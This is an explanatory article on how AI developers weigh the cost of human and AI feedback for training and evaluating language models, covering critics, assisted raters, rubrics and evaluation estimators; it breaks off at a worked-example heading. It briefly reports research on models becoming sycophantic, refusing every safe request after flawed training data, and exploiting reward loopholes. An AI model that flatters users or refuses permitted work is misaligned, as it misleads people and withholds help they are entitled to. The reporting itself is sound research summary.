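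Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) report a more positive result in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. Their method needed 33% to 68% fewer labels on two datasets of human preferences, which would save $4,290 to $8,840 on a job that otherwise takes 10,000 labels at $1.30 each. The method looks for uncertain comparisons and spreads its choices over different kinds of prompt to avoid paying for redundant labels.

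Zhou and Biyik also repeated their control experiments with crowdsourced human labels. The advantage of active selection disappeared, and none of the five methods beat its own random version. They think this is probably because the labels came from many people with different preferences, while their method assumes a single rater.

Active selection may help recent language models less. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested one selection rule on four models with up to 7 billion parameters, using reward models and LLM judges instead of people. The rule did not consistently improve win rate over random pairs, and each cycle of selecting and training took about 20 times as long. Its main benefit was stability. With two of the judges, random selection sometimes ruined the smallest of the older models, lowering its benchmark accuracy by 10 to 12 points on average, while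 active selection left its accuracy almost unchanged.

The studies by Gleave and Irving, Melo and colleagues, and Zhou and Biyik used existing human labels, so they counted labels but could not measure how long raters take to judge selected pairs. A developer can measure both in a pilot where the same raters judge 5,000 random pairs and 5,000 selected ones in mixed order, then judge 500 of each again a few days later. At $1.30 a label, this costs $14,300, and the developer can still train on the labels. The developer should pay by the hour, because at a fixed price per label, raters would earn less per hour if they took longer over difficult pairs.

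## Using AI assistance to make raters more accurate

So far, spending more on raters has mostly meant spending less on models. But spending on one can also make the other more valuable. A better model writes answers that are harder to judge, but it can also help raters judge them, for example by pointing out errors they would miss.

Suppose an unassisted label costs $1 and is right 70% of the time, and assistance doubles the price but raises accuracy to 85%. By the (2p − 1)² measure of information:

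unassisted: 0.4² = 0.16 per label, or 0.16 / 1 = 0.16 per dollar

assisted: 0.7² = 0.49 per label, or 0.49 / 2 = 0.245 per dollar

An assisted label costs twice as much as an unassisted one but provides about three times as much information, so each dollar buys 53% more information. At that price, assistance pays for itself if it raises accuracy above 78.3%. It also compares well with collecting extra votes, since a majority vote of five unassisted raters costs $5, compared with $2 for one assisted label, and is right 83.7% of the time.

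Building a critic has a fixed cost. In this example, assisted raters could match $100,000 of unassisted work for about $65,300, so the developer can spend up to $34,700 on the critic before losing money. A small project would do better to rent a general-purpose model and prompt it for critiques.

### CriticGPT

OpenAI's CriticGPT was the first critic model to help people find more of the problems in a chatbot's real training data. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model to read a question and an answer containing code, quote parts of the answer and comment on what was wrong. In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open only files inside a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's path began with that name, and CriticGPT identified the flaw that a folder with a similar name would also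 pass.

Training a critic with human feedback requires people to judge which critiques are good, which is hard if they don't know what is wrong with the code. The team therefore paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and describe each one as if they had found it in a code review. The contractors could consult a critic, and were asked for bugs that the critic missed at least once in three attempts. Each contractor then ranked three model-written critiques alongside their own description of the bug. The team trained a reward model on these rankings and used PPO to train the critic against it. Critics trained without inserted bugs did far worse, probably because raters disagreed more about critiques of unmodified code.

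CriticGPT caught substantially more inserted bugs than contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and spent a median of 50 minutes on each review, which would cost $100 at a software engineer's rate of $120 an hour. Even ChatGPT, without CriticGPT's training, caught more bugs than they did. McAleese and colleagues think the main reason is that the contractors wrote shorter reviews, and the second is that they had gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries.

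By a rough extrapolation, ChatGPT would have needed about 30 times as much pretraining computation to catch as many inserted bugs as a CriticGPT model of the original size. The human labels used to train the critic therefore substituted for a large increase in model size.

In the human–critic teams, a contractor started from CriticGPT's comments and could delete, edit or add to them. The researchers tested these teams on bugs that raters had already found in ChatGPT's ordinary output. Compared with critiques by unassisted people, other contractors preferred the teams' critiques 60.4% of the time and those by CriticGPT alone 62.8% of the time. The teams were much more thorough than people working alone but no more thorough than CriticGPT. But they reported fewer imaginary bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT did, because the contractors often deleted its comments.

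A thorough critique does not guarantee a correct label. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes an experiment closer to an ordinary comparison, in which contractors had 20 minutes to decide, without running the code, which of two solutions to a difficult programming problem was correct. Critiques from an early model did not help them significantly. The bugs may have been too hard for the critic to spot, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve each problem and the critic had only one attempt at each critique. The paper also acknowledges that raters sometimes choose the wrong label after reading about an imaginary bug.

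Critics can also help developers decide which labels to recheck. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on training answers that one rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a person who read the critique found a fault serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Second raters without a critique gave similarly low ratings 6% of the time. The two groups judged different selections of answers, so the gap does not show how much a critique improves a person's judgement. But it suggests that developers could use critics to find bad labels with fewer rechecks, about four per error found instead of 17.

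### Bugs caught against false alarms

A critic that lists more problems will catch more real bugs and raise more false alarms. McAleese and colleagues used a search procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, to adjust this balance without retraining the critic. The procedure makes the critic begin a comment by quoting part of the answer, samples four continuations, and keeps the two that the reward model scores highest. It then makes the critic add another comment to each, and repeats this until it has produced 28 critiques over four rounds. The final choice is the critique with the highest

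reward model's score + length bonus × number of quoted passages

Suppose one critique scores 1.0 and quotes two passages, while another scores 0.4 and quotes five. With a length bonus of 0.1 per passage, the shorter critique has the higher total, 1.2 to 0.9, but raising the bonus to 0.3 puts the longer one ahead, 1.9 to 1.6.

Varying the bonus traces a Pareto front between thoroughness and false alarms. The human–critic teams lay beyond this front, since they raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT could at the same thoroughness. McAleese and colleagues do not know which point on the front produces the best training labels. Finding out would have required collecting labels and training a policy for each point, which was too expensive.

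OpenAI's later work offers a rule for individual comments. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, aim for comments with a high value of

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

If a missed error would cost $20, checking a comment costs $2 and a false alarm costs another $3, a critic's comment is worth showing when it has at least a 22% chance of being right. If the error would cost only $4, the comment needs at least a 71% chance. Trębacz and colleagues therefore use different settings for critics that people read and critics that score code automatically during training. People stop using a critic that wastes their time, so only the automatic critic can be oversensitive.

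### Evidence without a verdict

Human–AI complementarity means that people and AI together do better than either does alone. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind achieved this in fact-checking. They used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's responses, each already marked as accurate or inaccurate by specially trained raters. An AI checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of valid runs that agreed with the most common verdict.

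The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and a majority of unassisted raters on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, however, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Sending just those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%:

280 / 1,918 × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points

Jain and colleagues then tested nine forms of assistance. The table compares individual raters' accuracy on the 280 low-confidence sentences with two of these forms.

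| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row. Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much, so they did much better than unassisted raters when the AI was right and much worse when it was wrong. Those who saw only the evidence did better when the AI was right without doing worse when it was wrong. Showing one argument for each verdict, as in a debate, avoided over-reliance but did not improve accuracy, possibly because raters ignored the long text.

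Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict over-relied on them even though the interface warned that the AI could be wrong. They still did so in an experiment where they could double their hourly pay by reaching 80% accuracy.

All the forms of assistance made raters slower. Raters with evidence judged about 15 sentences an hour, compared with 25 for unassisted raters in the first experiment, although the unassisted raters had easier sentences. It is therefore reasonable to assume that this kind of help doubles the price per label.

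Overall accuracy reached 91.3% when evidence-assisted raters judged the low-confidence sentences by majority vote. Some of this gain may have come from practice, because people from the earlier experiments could take part again. In a later round with more practised raters, the AI and raters together reached 90.3% accuracy when the raters had no assistance and 90.5% when they saw evidence. Showing these raters the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy on low-confidence sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A developer who can keep the same raters for months may therefore gain as much accuracy from their experience as from an assistant.

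*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) also found that nearly all of the benefit of using AI in fact-checking came from letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about and sending the uncertain ones to people. Showing people the AI's prediction added a negligible amount, and people made less effort when the prediction was confident.

### Raters who inherit the AI's errors

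The main objection to assistance is that raters might always defer to an AI that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation, which could cancel the benefit of involving people (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025).

Overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of items. The first two columns below give a rater's accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong.

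| | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unassisted | 73.75% | 55% | 70% |
| Assisted | 98% | 33% | 85% |

These raters match those in the opening example, where assistance was clearly worth the money. But with many votes per item, the unassisted majority would approach 100% accuracy, because most raters choose correctly on both kinds of item. The assisted majority would approach only 80%, because most raters repeat the AI's errors. The developer would then pay $2 per vote for labels that the AI could supply for about a cent each.

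In Shi, Christ and colleagues' *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), 416 people judged 3,957 items, deciding, for example, whether a robot's plan was unsafe or a chatbot was being deceptive. The most common answer among three unassisted raters was right 62.5% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3% of the time. The raters' answer was right and Sonnet's was wrong on 12.7% of the items, so someone who always knew which of the two to trust would have been right 78.0% of the time.

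One form of assistance showed raters three possible answers from Sonnet in random order, each with a short reason. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7%. But on the items Sonnet got wrong, raters' accuracy fell from 36.7% to 20.6%, so they could correct it on only about 7% of all items. In the other form, Gemini split the question into smaller parts and answered most of them in advance. Overall accuracy rose to 64.5%, but accuracy on the items Gemini got wrong fell from 36.2% to 21.8%.

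Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted ratings in separate studies and could not confirm that they had assigned people at random, so differences between the two groups of raters may explain part of these results. The AI assistants also could not search the web, which may be why the three-answer method lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on a set of factual questions.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave raters GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers on questions where it had low confidence. Raters' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, while the AI alone scored 37.7%. With only 122 test questions, that 0.6-point difference is too small to show whether assisted raters are more accurate than the AI. Raters improved by 17.4 points when the AI's suggestions were right, but the 5.3-point gain when they were wrong was not statistically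 significant.

One reply to the objection is that the errors raters inherit from the AI matter less if the alternative is unassisted labels. In the invented example, AI assistance raises accuracy from 70% to 85% for a developer who buys one label per item, even though some of the remaining errors are the AI's. The objection is more serious when the developer pays people specifically to correct AI labels. McAleese and colleagues also warn that a critic could introduce consistent new biases that make the trained policy worse.

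A second response is to change what raters see and when they see it. Showing evidence without a verdict worked for Jain's less practised raters. Shi and colleagues suggest asking raters for a judgement before showing them any advice. This takes longer, but it lets the developer measure over-reliance directly by recording how often raters change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the advice.

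Developers can also limit assistance to the items where the AI is unsure. This would miss errors the AI makes with high confidence, because no person would see them. A critic from another developer might help, but probably not as much as an independent person would. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between Sonnet's errors and Gemini's, compared with 0.41 between people's errors and a model's.

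### A test at equal cost

A developer deciding whether to buy AI assistance should compare unassisted raters, assisted raters and the AI alone on the same items. The developer should randomly assign each rater to work with or without assistance, and record how long they take. For 500 items, having experts verify the labels might cost $3,750 ($7.50 each), while unassisted labels cost $500, assisted labels $1,000 and AI labels about $5.

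If the accuracies are 70% and 85%, 500 items are enough to detect the 15-point difference, which would have a standard error of about 2.6 points. Measuring over-reliance takes more data because it uses only the items that the AI gets wrong. With only 100 of these, a drop as large as the one in Shi's experiment would probably be visible, but a drop of five points would not.

The developer then has to compare the three options at equal cost. A budget of $10,000 buys 10,000 unassisted labels, equivalent to 1,600 error-free ones, or 5,000 assisted labels, equivalent to 2,450. It also buys a million AI labels, which would look far better by the same measure even at 80% accuracy. But the measure assumes independent errors, so it overstates the value of labels from an AI that tends to repeat its mistakes. A fairer comparison spends the same amount on each option, including a stronger AI labeller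 or more votes per item, then trains a reward model on each set of labels and tests it on the verified items. The developer should also test sending only low-confidence items to people.

Small differences in how data is collected can reverse the result. On one dataset, Shi and colleagues initially had about seven unassisted ratings per question but only three assisted ones, which made the unassisted group look better because more people were voting. On another dataset, their software discarded 25.8% of the unassisted responses because of their format, but only 0.08% of those from one of the assisted groups. This difference accounted for most of that assisted group's apparent advantage.

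The developer will need to repeat the test because raters improve with practice and models change. Collecting a small random share of labels without AI assistance throughout the project makes this easier and shows whether raters can still find errors that the AI misses.

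## How developers have struck the balance in practice

Few developers publish what they pay for feedback, and hardly any say that they calculated a Pareto front. But developers do disclose in their technical reports how many labels they bought, and sometimes why. Multiplying those numbers by typical prices gives only a rough estimate of what they paid.

### InstructGPT: a small team

OpenAI bought a modest amount of data from carefully chosen contractors. Ouyang and colleagues kept the team to about 40 so that researchers and contractors could stay in close contact. The researchers looked for people who agreed with them on at least 75% of test items and whose demonstrations scored about 6 out of 7.

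A model trained by such a small team might learn only that team's tastes. To test for this, the researchers split the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in the training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters in the group left out 69.6%. Raters who had supplied no training data and had not taken the screening test preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original team did. But they came from the same vendors, so they may not represent users in general.

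OpenAI also tried free data, fine-tuning GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections, FLAN and T0. It compared the resulting models with a baseline trained on its own 13,000 demonstrations. Raters preferred the FLAN model to the baseline 30% of the time and the T0 model 27% of the time, compared with 73% for InstructGPT. The public collections consisted largely of tasks that a program can score, such as classification. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of customer requests, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up 57%.

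The first prompts for training InstructGPT cost more than later ones because contractors had to write most of them. Customers rarely sent instructions to the original GPT-3, so contractors wrote 89% of the prompts for the demonstrations. Once customers could use an early InstructGPT, they supplied 80% of the prompts for the reward model. OpenAI also saved computing by using a 6-billion-parameter reward model, even for the 175-billion-parameter policy. A larger reward model was sometimes unstable in training.

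### Llama 2: from demonstrations to comparisons

Meta bought far more labels. It began with demonstrations, and found that several thousand good ones from its own vendors worked better than millions of examples from third parties. It had collected 27,540 demonstrations when it stopped. Researchers had by then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the model's answers were often as good as those people had written, so they shifted the labeling effort to comparisons between answers.

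*Llama 2* gives a further reason for the switch. People differ a lot in how well they write, and a model trained on their demonstrations learns from the bad ones too and can't do much better than the best writers. Many on the team had initially preferred demonstrations because each one contains more information.

Meta's raters supplied 1,418,091 comparisons. At $1.30 each, these would cost about $1.84 million, but the true figure was probably higher because the raters wrote the prompts themselves and the average example was about 800 tokens long, three times as long as in Anthropic's helpfulness data. Meta trained five successive versions of the model with reinforcement learning and collected new comparisons before each round. The average was about 284,000 comparisons per version, or $369,000 at the same price.

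Meta also got more information from each comparison by asking raters how much better the chosen response was, on a four-point scale. It used the answer to set a margin, which it subtracted from the difference in reward before calculating the Bradley–Terry probability. If the reward model scores the chosen response 1 point higher, the training penalty is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1 (an invented value), so the margin pushes the two scores further apart during training. Meta used large margins for clear preferences and small ones for slight preferences. For its first 2022 assistant, Anthropic instead left out comparisons where the rater had expressed only the weakest preference, according to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), so it paid for labels that it did not use.

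GPT-4 could have judged the responses more cheaply than human raters. On Meta's helpfulness test, GPT-4 agreed with the raters 58.6% of the time, while Meta's reward model agreed with them 63.2% of the time. This comparison favours Meta's model because it was trained on judgements from the same pool of raters. On pairs where the raters had marked one response "significantly better", Meta's model agreed with them 80.7% of the time, and Meta argued that these pairs matter most.

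Reward model accuracy was still rising when Meta stopped collecting data, but another batch might have cost more than the improvement was worth. Meta also found that the choice of vendor markedly affected the finished model, so a developer may gain more from switching vendors than from buying more data from the same one.

### Constitutional AI: people for helpfulness, AI for harmlessness

For *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic trained one reward model on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness. Human labels for the harmlessness comparisons would have cost about $238,000 at $1.30 each, while AI labels would cost about $1,800 at a 2026 price of one cent each.

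Anthropic gave three main reasons other than cost. Crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions at all, so Anthropic wanted one that would explain its objections. It also wanted to be able to change its goals for the assistant without collecting new human labels, and to learn how far AI could supervise other AI. Bai and colleagues note that they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They left out human harmlessness labels as an experiment, to show that the method worked without them, and did not calculate that this split was optimal.

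A model first criticised its own answers to harmful requests and rewrote them, and the developer fine-tuned a model on the rewritten answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote pairs of answers, which the AI compared using a list of 16 principles. People still wrote many of the harmful requests and evaluated the finished models.

The team got much better results by training on the AI's probability that each answer was better, for example 0.6 for one and 0.4 for the other, than by training only on which answer it preferred. When the AI reasoned step by step first, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1. Limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 improved the results at no extra labelling cost.

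Bai and colleagues plotted helpfulness against harmlessness and found that policies trained with AI feedback were less harmful at a given level of helpfulness than those trained on human labels. The plot is a rough Pareto front, but it omits cost. The comparison is also not quite fair to the human labels, because raters in the final evaluation were told to prefer answers that were not evasive, while the raters who supplied the older training labels were not. Better instructions for those earlier raters might have removed part of the difference.

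AI feedback did not prevent overoptimisation. With too much training, the policy became overly harsh or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its answers to harmful requests.

### Rule-based rewards

OpenAI found a way to use even less human data for safety training. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke the company's instructions for raters into simple statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response is judgemental". A language model, the grader, estimates the probability that each statement is true of a response. The reward is then

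reward model's score + w₁ × probability 1 + w₂ × probability 2 + …

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to a refusal that lectures the user and 1.0 to a polite one. If the grader puts the probability of judgemental language at 0.9 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and the weight on that probability is −0.8, the totals are 0.48 and 0.92, so the polite refusal scores higher. A program sets the weights by searching for values that rank AI-written examples in the right order, which takes a few minutes on a laptop.

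Researchers labelled 518 responses in order to write and test the grader's prompts. For comparison, they had experienced raters score four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts, or 26,800 responses in all. At $1.30 each, those ratings would cost about $34,800. If a researcher earning $120 an hour needs ten minutes per response, the 518 labels would cost about $10,400, excluding the time spent improving the grader's prompts. The saving is therefore at most about 70%, even though the researchers labelled only about 2% as many responses as the raters.

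The table shows how the resulting policies did when researchers on the team judged them without knowing which was which.

| Safety training | No disallowed content | No needless refusal | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

None of the three beats another on both of the first two measures. The rules have the highest F1 score, a kind of average that drops sharply if either measure is low. A developer who gave safety strict priority would choose the human ratings.

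The human data was also badly flawed at first, and the first policy trained on it refused every safe request in the test. Raters had instructions to collect varied responses, but only a third of the safe prompts included a refusal with a low rating, so the reward model hardly learned that refusing could be a mistake. The faulty data made up only 1% of the reward model's training set. The team discovered the problem only after a full training run, and repaired the data by adding refusals to all the safe prompts. The table shows the repaired version. With rules, the team could have corrected a mistake across all the data at once by editing a prompt.

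This method saves on raters only if the developer has a capable grader model. On the 518 labelled responses, graders of four sizes, from smallest to largest, were right 44%, 68%, 75% and 94% of the time. The largest was about the size of GPT-4, and the next largest was trained with about 0.5% as much computing. Mu and colleagues also warn that rules are harder to write for subjective qualities, such as whether an essay is good, and suggest using human comparisons for those.

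OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* says the company has used rule-based rewards since it launched GPT-4. This is one of the few cases where a closed developer has confirmed using a published method in its products.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can replace the rater or grader. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, run code against tests, or check that a response is under 100 words. The reward is 1 if the response passes and 0 if it fails. Each check costs almost nothing, and neither fatigue nor a confident tone affects the reward. The developer still has to obtain problems with reliable answers, and the check usually covers only the result.

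DeepSeek made the approach widely known in January 2025 with R1, which learned much of its mathematics and programming this way. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that publishes its training data and methods, had used it shortly before for its OLMo 2 models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes three stages of training: demonstrations, then preference pairs that GPT-4o judged, then reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics and on instructions with checkable constraints.

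After the last stage, the 13-billion-parameter model was worse at mathematics than an earlier development version. The team trained it twice more, first on the school problems and then on the competition problems. The answers were already available, so the only extra cost was computing.

When a program cannot check the answer, developers still compare responses, at least to evaluate the model. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports separate comparisons with a Gemini model for instruction following and writing quality. On more than 800 fiction prompts, DeepSeek's model won 61% of the comparisons for instruction following and 81% for writing quality, a difference that a single overall preference would have hidden.

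### Preference pairs without raters

Olmo 3, the successor to OLMo 2, used no human raters in its preference stage. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), named for a side effect, reports that Olmo 3 learned from 125,000 pairs that a GPT model judged, 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations and 125,000 pairs that nobody judged. In the last group, the response from the larger of two Qwen models counted as better, the same rule that Melikidze and colleagues tested as DeltaQwen.

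Human labels for all 260,000 pairs would have cost $338,000 at $1.30 each. AI judgements for 125,000 pairs cost about $1,250 at one cent each, and the size rule costs nothing beyond generating the responses.

*Olmo 3* (2025) reports that preference data improved results when the preferred response was much better than the rejected one. Simply using stronger models to write the responses brought no improvement over the OLMo 2 data. Pairs ranked by a judge model and pairs that favoured the larger model's response improved different skills, and combining them worked best overall. Performance on different tasks peaked at different amounts of data, so adding more did not always help.

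The cheap labels had side effects. The pairs had a length bias before filtering, and the two responses differed by more than about 540 tokens in a fifth of the judged pairs. After the preference stage, the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of sycophancy, or agreeing with users to please them, more than doubled, and later training with checkable rewards did not undo the increase. Training on the judged pairs alone led to less sycophancy than training on the size-rule pairs alone, so paying for a judge had some benefit that might not show up in an average benchmark score.

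| Project | Feedback from people | Who gave it | Feedback from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | rankings for 33,000 prompts | about 40 screened contractors | none |
| Constitutional AI, 2022 | 135,296 comparisons | crowdworkers | 182,831 comparisons |
| Llama 2, 2023 | 1,418,091 comparisons | raters from several vendors | none in Meta's own comparisons |
| Rule-based rewards, 2024 (safety only) | 518 labelled responses | OpenAI researchers | scores for responses during training |
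| Olmo 3, 2025 (preference stage) | none | no one | 260,000 pairs, half of them with no judge |

Olmo 3 still depends indirectly on human feedback, because OpenAI used human feedback to train earlier GPT models and the judge probably learned from it too. Olmo 3's low labelling costs are therefore a poor guide to what a frontier developer needs to spend, since it has no stronger model to use.

### Experts who write rubrics

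Legal advice and financial analysis can't be checked with a simple test, as code can, so developers pay experts to write a rubric for each prompt, listing what a good response should contain. A language model then scores responses against the rubric. Moonshot AI used a related method for Kimi K2 in 2025, combining automatic checks with a model that judged its own open-ended answers against written criteria.

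The scoring formula in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains models to write research reports, is a weighted average:

rubric reward = sum of (weight × score) / sum of weights

A language model scores each criterion from 0 to 4, and the formula divides that score by 4. Suppose three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 1, and a report scores 4, 2 and 0. Its rubric reward is (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 9, or 0.72. The rubric counts for half of the total reward, and format, citations and use of search make up the rest.

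A weighted average can give too much credit to a response that fails an essential criterion. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), the instructions for writing a rubric define an essential criterion as one whose omission invalidates the response. But under the formula above, a report that failed the criterion with a weight of 5 and met the other two would still get a reward of 0.44. A developer who considers a criterion essential should set the reward to zero when a response fails it.

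Most of what is publicly known about expert rubric writing comes from the press. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. Many worked for Mercor, which recruits professionals to produce training data and has had OpenAI and Anthropic as clients. On one project, several hundred people wrote prompts, ideal answers and detailed rubrics. They spent hours on each task, and other workers then reviewed the result. Some clients want only prompts that their current model fails, which are harder to write.

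Workers said that requirements grew while pay and time allowances shrank. One retail expert's allowance fell from eight hours per task to five, then to three and a half. She began asking chatbots to help her write prompts, which the data companies forbid. A buyer of such work pays expert rates for something partly written by AI.

### When a rubric pays for itself

A comparison costs about the same however many the developer buys. A rubric is expensive to write but very cheap to use, so the cost per response depends on how many responses it scores. Compared with having an expert score each response directly, it breaks even at

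number of responses = cost of the rubric / (cost of an expert's score − cost of an AI score)

Take three and a half hours of work at $90 an hour, the median rate for mathematics and science experts, which comes to $315. An expert who needs five minutes to score a response costs $7.50. If the rubric has 20 criteria and the AI checks each one for $0.0003, as in Banerjee and colleagues' estimate for a single judgement, an AI score costs $0.006. The rubric breaks even at

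315 / (7.50 − 0.006) = 42.03

so it is cheaper from the 43rd response onwards. With the original allowance of eight hours, it costs $720 and is cheaper from the 97th.

If the policy writes 16 responses each time a prompt comes up during reinforcement learning, the $315 rubric costs less than expert scoring by the third time. After ten times, scoring all 160 responses with the rubric has cost about $316, or $1.97 each, compared with $1,200 for expert scores.

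No developer would pay experts to score every response during training, so the more realistic alternative to rubrics is a reward model, which is also cheap to run once trained. For $315,000, a developer can buy 1,000 rubrics or 42,000 expert comparisons. A reward model trained on those comparisons can score responses to any prompt, whereas each rubric covers only one. The rubrics are worth more if experts tend to miss errors when they compare whole answers, or if the developer needs to know why a response scored badly. OpenAI's safety rules fall between the two in coverage, since one set of about 20 statements applies to thousands of similar prompts.

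Rubrics may also stay useful for longer than comparisons. Meta needed new comparisons for each version of Llama 2, but developers can use a rubric to score responses from any model. A rubric stops being useful when the policy meets every criterion, because all the responses then get the same score. This is probably one reason clients ask for prompts their models fail.

An AI can also write the rubric. For *RankBuffer* (2026), a DeepSeek model read each prompt and seven ranked responses to it, then wrote three to five criteria, each with a weight from 1 to 5. The criteria stayed fixed throughout training. If an AI-written rubric costs ten cents, a developer can buy more than 3,000 for the price of one written by an expert.

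Some evidence suggests that AI-written rubrics are good enough for creative writing. *Writer-R1* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write rubrics, using 19,000 examples from a larger model. Three DeepSeek models then revised their writing using either its rubrics or ones that people had curated. The AI-written rubrics matched the curated ones with the oldest model (both scored 0.803) and did slightly better with the newest (0.864 against 0.838). The experiment tested rubrics as advice for revising a text, which is less demanding than using them as rewards, where the policy has thousands of attempts to find a loophole. Developers also hire experts for their knowledge of what matters in specialised work, such as a merger contract, and an AI is less likely to have that knowledge.

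### How much the industry spends

According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write standards for good work. The outlet gives no source for the figure, but the size of the market makes it plausible. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. If each worked ten hours at $45 an hour, the starting rate in one of its project advertisements, they would earn $13.5 million a week, or about $700 million a year. The ten hours are a guess, and the estimate leaves out Mercor's fee and all of its competitors.

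Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) names Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 as other firms that supply specialists to developers such as OpenAI and Meta. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of participants on Prolific, a British platform for data work. As AI took over routine comparisons, some of the spending on people moved to experts, who produce fewer items at a much higher price.

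## Checking the result with a limited evaluation budget

A developer can add up what each plan cost, but has to test the finished models to learn how good they are and which plans are on the Pareto front. Reward model accuracy and LLM judges' scores are cheaper than human ratings, but both can improve while people like the model less. The developer therefore has to pay some people to judge the finished models, using money that could have bought training data.

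Small differences are expensive to detect. Among the four invented plans used earlier, A won 60% of comparisons and C won 75%. With 76 human ratings per plan, that gap is twice its standard error, and at $1.30 per rating, this costs under $100 per plan. B won 63% and D won 62%, so it takes about 18,700 ratings per plan for their gap to reach twice its standard error. That would cost roughly $48,700 for the two plans, more than either plan itself cost. A developer without that money should treat B and D as tied on win rate.

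A modest evaluation takes little away from training. Suppose a developer has $13,000 for 10,000 training comparisons and moves $1,000 of it, enough for 769 comparisons, to evaluation. In Stiennon's experiments, doubling the comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points to reward model accuracy, so training on 769 fewer would lower accuracy by about 0.13 points. With 769 evaluation ratings, the developer could estimate a win rate near 50% with a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

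### Correcting AI ratings with human ones

At one cent each, the same $1,000 buys 100,000 AI ratings, with a standard error of only 0.16 points. But *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) points out that a large set of AI labels gives a biased estimate, while a small set of human labels gives a noisy one.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, worked out the cheapest way to combine the two. An AI rates every response, and a person also rates a randomly chosen share p of them. A win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. If only the AI rates a response, its rating stands. If a person rates it too, the response counts as

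AI rating + (human rating − AI rating) / p

The estimated win rate is the average over all the responses.

Dividing by p scales up each correction to account for the responses that nobody checked. Suppose p is 20% and the AI marks five losses as wins. On average, a person checks one of the five. That one counts as 1 + (0 − 1)/0.2 = −4, and the other four count as 1 each, so the total is 0, the true number of wins. The estimate is therefore unbiased, however poor the AI's ratings are.

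It can still be imprecise, because by chance a person may check none of the five, or two. For n responses, the expected squared error is

error = (V − M + M/p) / n

Here V is the variance of the human ratings, and M is the average squared difference between the AI's rating and the person's. If people rate everything, p is 1, M cancels out, and the error is the usual V/n. With h as the price of a human label and a as the price of an AI label, the cost is

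cost = n × (p × h + a)

A budget B therefore pays for B / (p × h + a) responses. Putting this in place of n gives

error × B = (p × h + a) × (V − M + M/p)

When multiplied out, the right-hand side has two terms that depend on p. One, h × (V − M) × p, grows with p, and the other, a × M / p, shrinks. Their product is the same for every p, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

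p = √( (a/h) × M / (V − M) )

If this is more than 1, or if M is at least as large as V, people should rate everything. The best share does not depend on the budget.

### A worked example

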